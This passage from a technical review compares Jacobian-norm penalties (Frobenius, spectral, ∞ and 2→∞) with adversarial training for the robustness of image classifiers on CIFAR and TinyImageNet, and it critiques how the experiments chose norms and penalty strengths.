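Both procedures can also miss the true maximum. Tsyganov and colleagues give the example of a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Its 2→∞ norm is 2, but with probability 0.295 the power method settles on the smaller row and returns 1. An attack that followed the same steps would also stop at the smaller row. The theorem therefore equates adversarial training with a penalty on the power method's estimate of the norm, which can be lower than the exact norm.

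Roth and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network, both with batch normalization. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image, and a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer. They set the penalty weights so that clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network, because otherwise one method could gain robustness by giving up more accuracy.

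The Jacobian penalty made the networks as robust to ten-step attacks as adversarial training did. The layer penalty barely helped. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty also strongly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer (not of the logits), while the layer penalty left them almost as they were after ordinary training. So in these networks, small layer norms did not produce a small Jacobian, a link that Liang and Huang's experiment did not test.

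The theorem pairs the spectral penalty with ℓ2 attacks, so the penalty's success is little evidence about attacks in other norms. For CIFAR-10, the ∞→2 norm of the Jacobian can be up to 55 times the spectral norm, so a spectral penalty limits the response to ℓ∞ attacks only to within that factor. The steady ratio that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found suggests that the worst case is unlikely, but their result concerned the loss gradient of a different network.

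### Four Jacobian penalties compared

Tsyganov and colleagues compared four Jacobian norms directly. They trained a WideResNet-16-10, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pictures. The training loss was

$$\mathcal L + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|^2,$$

where J is the Jacobian of the logits and the norm is Frobenius, spectral, ∞ or 2→∞. They tested the networks with two attacks of size 2/255: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, and PGD with two steps. The ± figures are the spread over three training runs.

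| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75.5 ± 0.2 | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.6 | 32.0 ± 1.1 |
| Frobenius | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 13.3 ± 0.2 | 23.5 ± 0.2 | 31.6 ± 0.2 |
| Spectral | 75.7 ± 0.3 | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 23.3 ± 0.7 | 32.0 ± 1.0 |
| ∞ | 75.8 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 0.2 | 23.7 ± 0.7 | 30.7 ± 1.2 |
| 2→∞ | 77.3 ± 0.1 | 14.5 ± 0.5 | 26.9 ± 0.5 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

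| TinyImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 20.2 ± 0.1 | 30.4 ± 0.3 | 30.9 ± 4.3 |
| Frobenius | 58.6 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 0.2 | 27.8 ± 0.9 |
| Spectral | 57.4 ± 0.8 | 20.0 ± 0.5 | 30.0 ± 1.1 | 28.2 ± 0.3 |
| ∞ | 57.1 ± 0.7 | 19.7 ± 1.0 | 29.6 ± 1.4 | 28.8 ± 0.9 |
| 2→∞ | 59.6 ± 0.9 | 23.4 ± 0.7 | 31.0 ± 1.0 | 24.9 ± 0.3 |

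The 2→∞ penalty scores highest in every accuracy column except FGSM on TinyImageNet, where it ties with the Frobenius penalty. Its lead is clear on CIFAR-100 and under PGD on TinyImageNet, but for clean accuracy on TinyImageNet it is about as large as the spread between runs.

The spectral penalty had no measurable effect, although it had worked in Roth and colleagues' experiment. Roth and colleagues had also expected a Frobenius penalty to protect less well than a spectral one against multi-step attacks. Here the Frobenius penalty did better under PGD on CIFAR-100 (13.3 versus 11.3 percent), and the two were close on TinyImageNet.

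The best-performing norm does not match the attacks. Tsyganov and colleagues write the Jacobian with one row per input and one column per class, the transpose of the layout used here. Their 2→∞ norm is therefore the 1→2 norm here, the largest ℓ2 response of the logits to a change in a single colour value. If their code uses the same layout as their text, the penalty corresponds to ℓ1 attacks, while FGSM and the usual form of PGD are ℓ∞ attacks. Their ∞ norm would likewise be the 1→1 norm here, so none of the four penalties would match the attacks.

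The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, so its square root is the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm. On CIFAR-100 this ratio runs from about 4.3 with the 2→∞ penalty to 5.7 without a penalty, although it could lie anywhere between 1 and 10. Training with very different penalties changed the ratio by a factor of only 1.3, and by 1.1 on TinyImageNet. Ranking these networks by Frobenius norm instead of spectral norm could therefore change their order only if their norms were already close. Tsyganov and colleagues don't report the norms themselves, and a lower stable rank doesn't imply a smaller Jacobian, so it is unclear whether the winning penalty worked by making the network less sensitive.

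The penalty also probably often fell on a row of the Jacobian that was not the longest, which would spread it over many inputs. Calculating every row length at every training step would take too long, so Tsyganov and colleagues estimate the lengths with random vectors, pick the row that seems longest and calculate its length exactly. On random matrices with 5,000 rows, this method needed about 400 iterations to be consistently accurate, even with a clear gap between the two longest rows. During training they used only five multiplications by the Jacobian for this method, compared with one for the Frobenius estimate and three for the spectral and ∞ estimates.

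The greatest weakness is that Tsyganov and colleagues don't report the values of λ for the image experiments or explain how they chose them. The same λ has quite a different effect in each norm. If all 3,072 rows were equally long, the squared Frobenius norm would be 3,072 times the squared 2→∞ norm. The effect of λ also depends on the units of the data. They divided pixel values by 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and by about 0.225 for TinyImageNet, so the same λ would penalize the same function of the original pixels about five times as heavily on CIFAR-100.

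Tsyganov and colleagues compare one result per norm, so a badly chosen penalty strength λ could make a norm look worse than it is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoided this problem by training at many strengths and comparing whole curves, and the difference between ℓ1 and ℓ2 then nearly disappeared. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues penalize the gradient of the loss, while Tsyganov and colleagues penalize the Jacobian of the logits. But the lead of the 2→∞ penalty could come from its strength, its noisy estimate or its norm. It is also unclear how much of the gain, measured with two-step attacks, would survive a stronger test such as AutoAttack.
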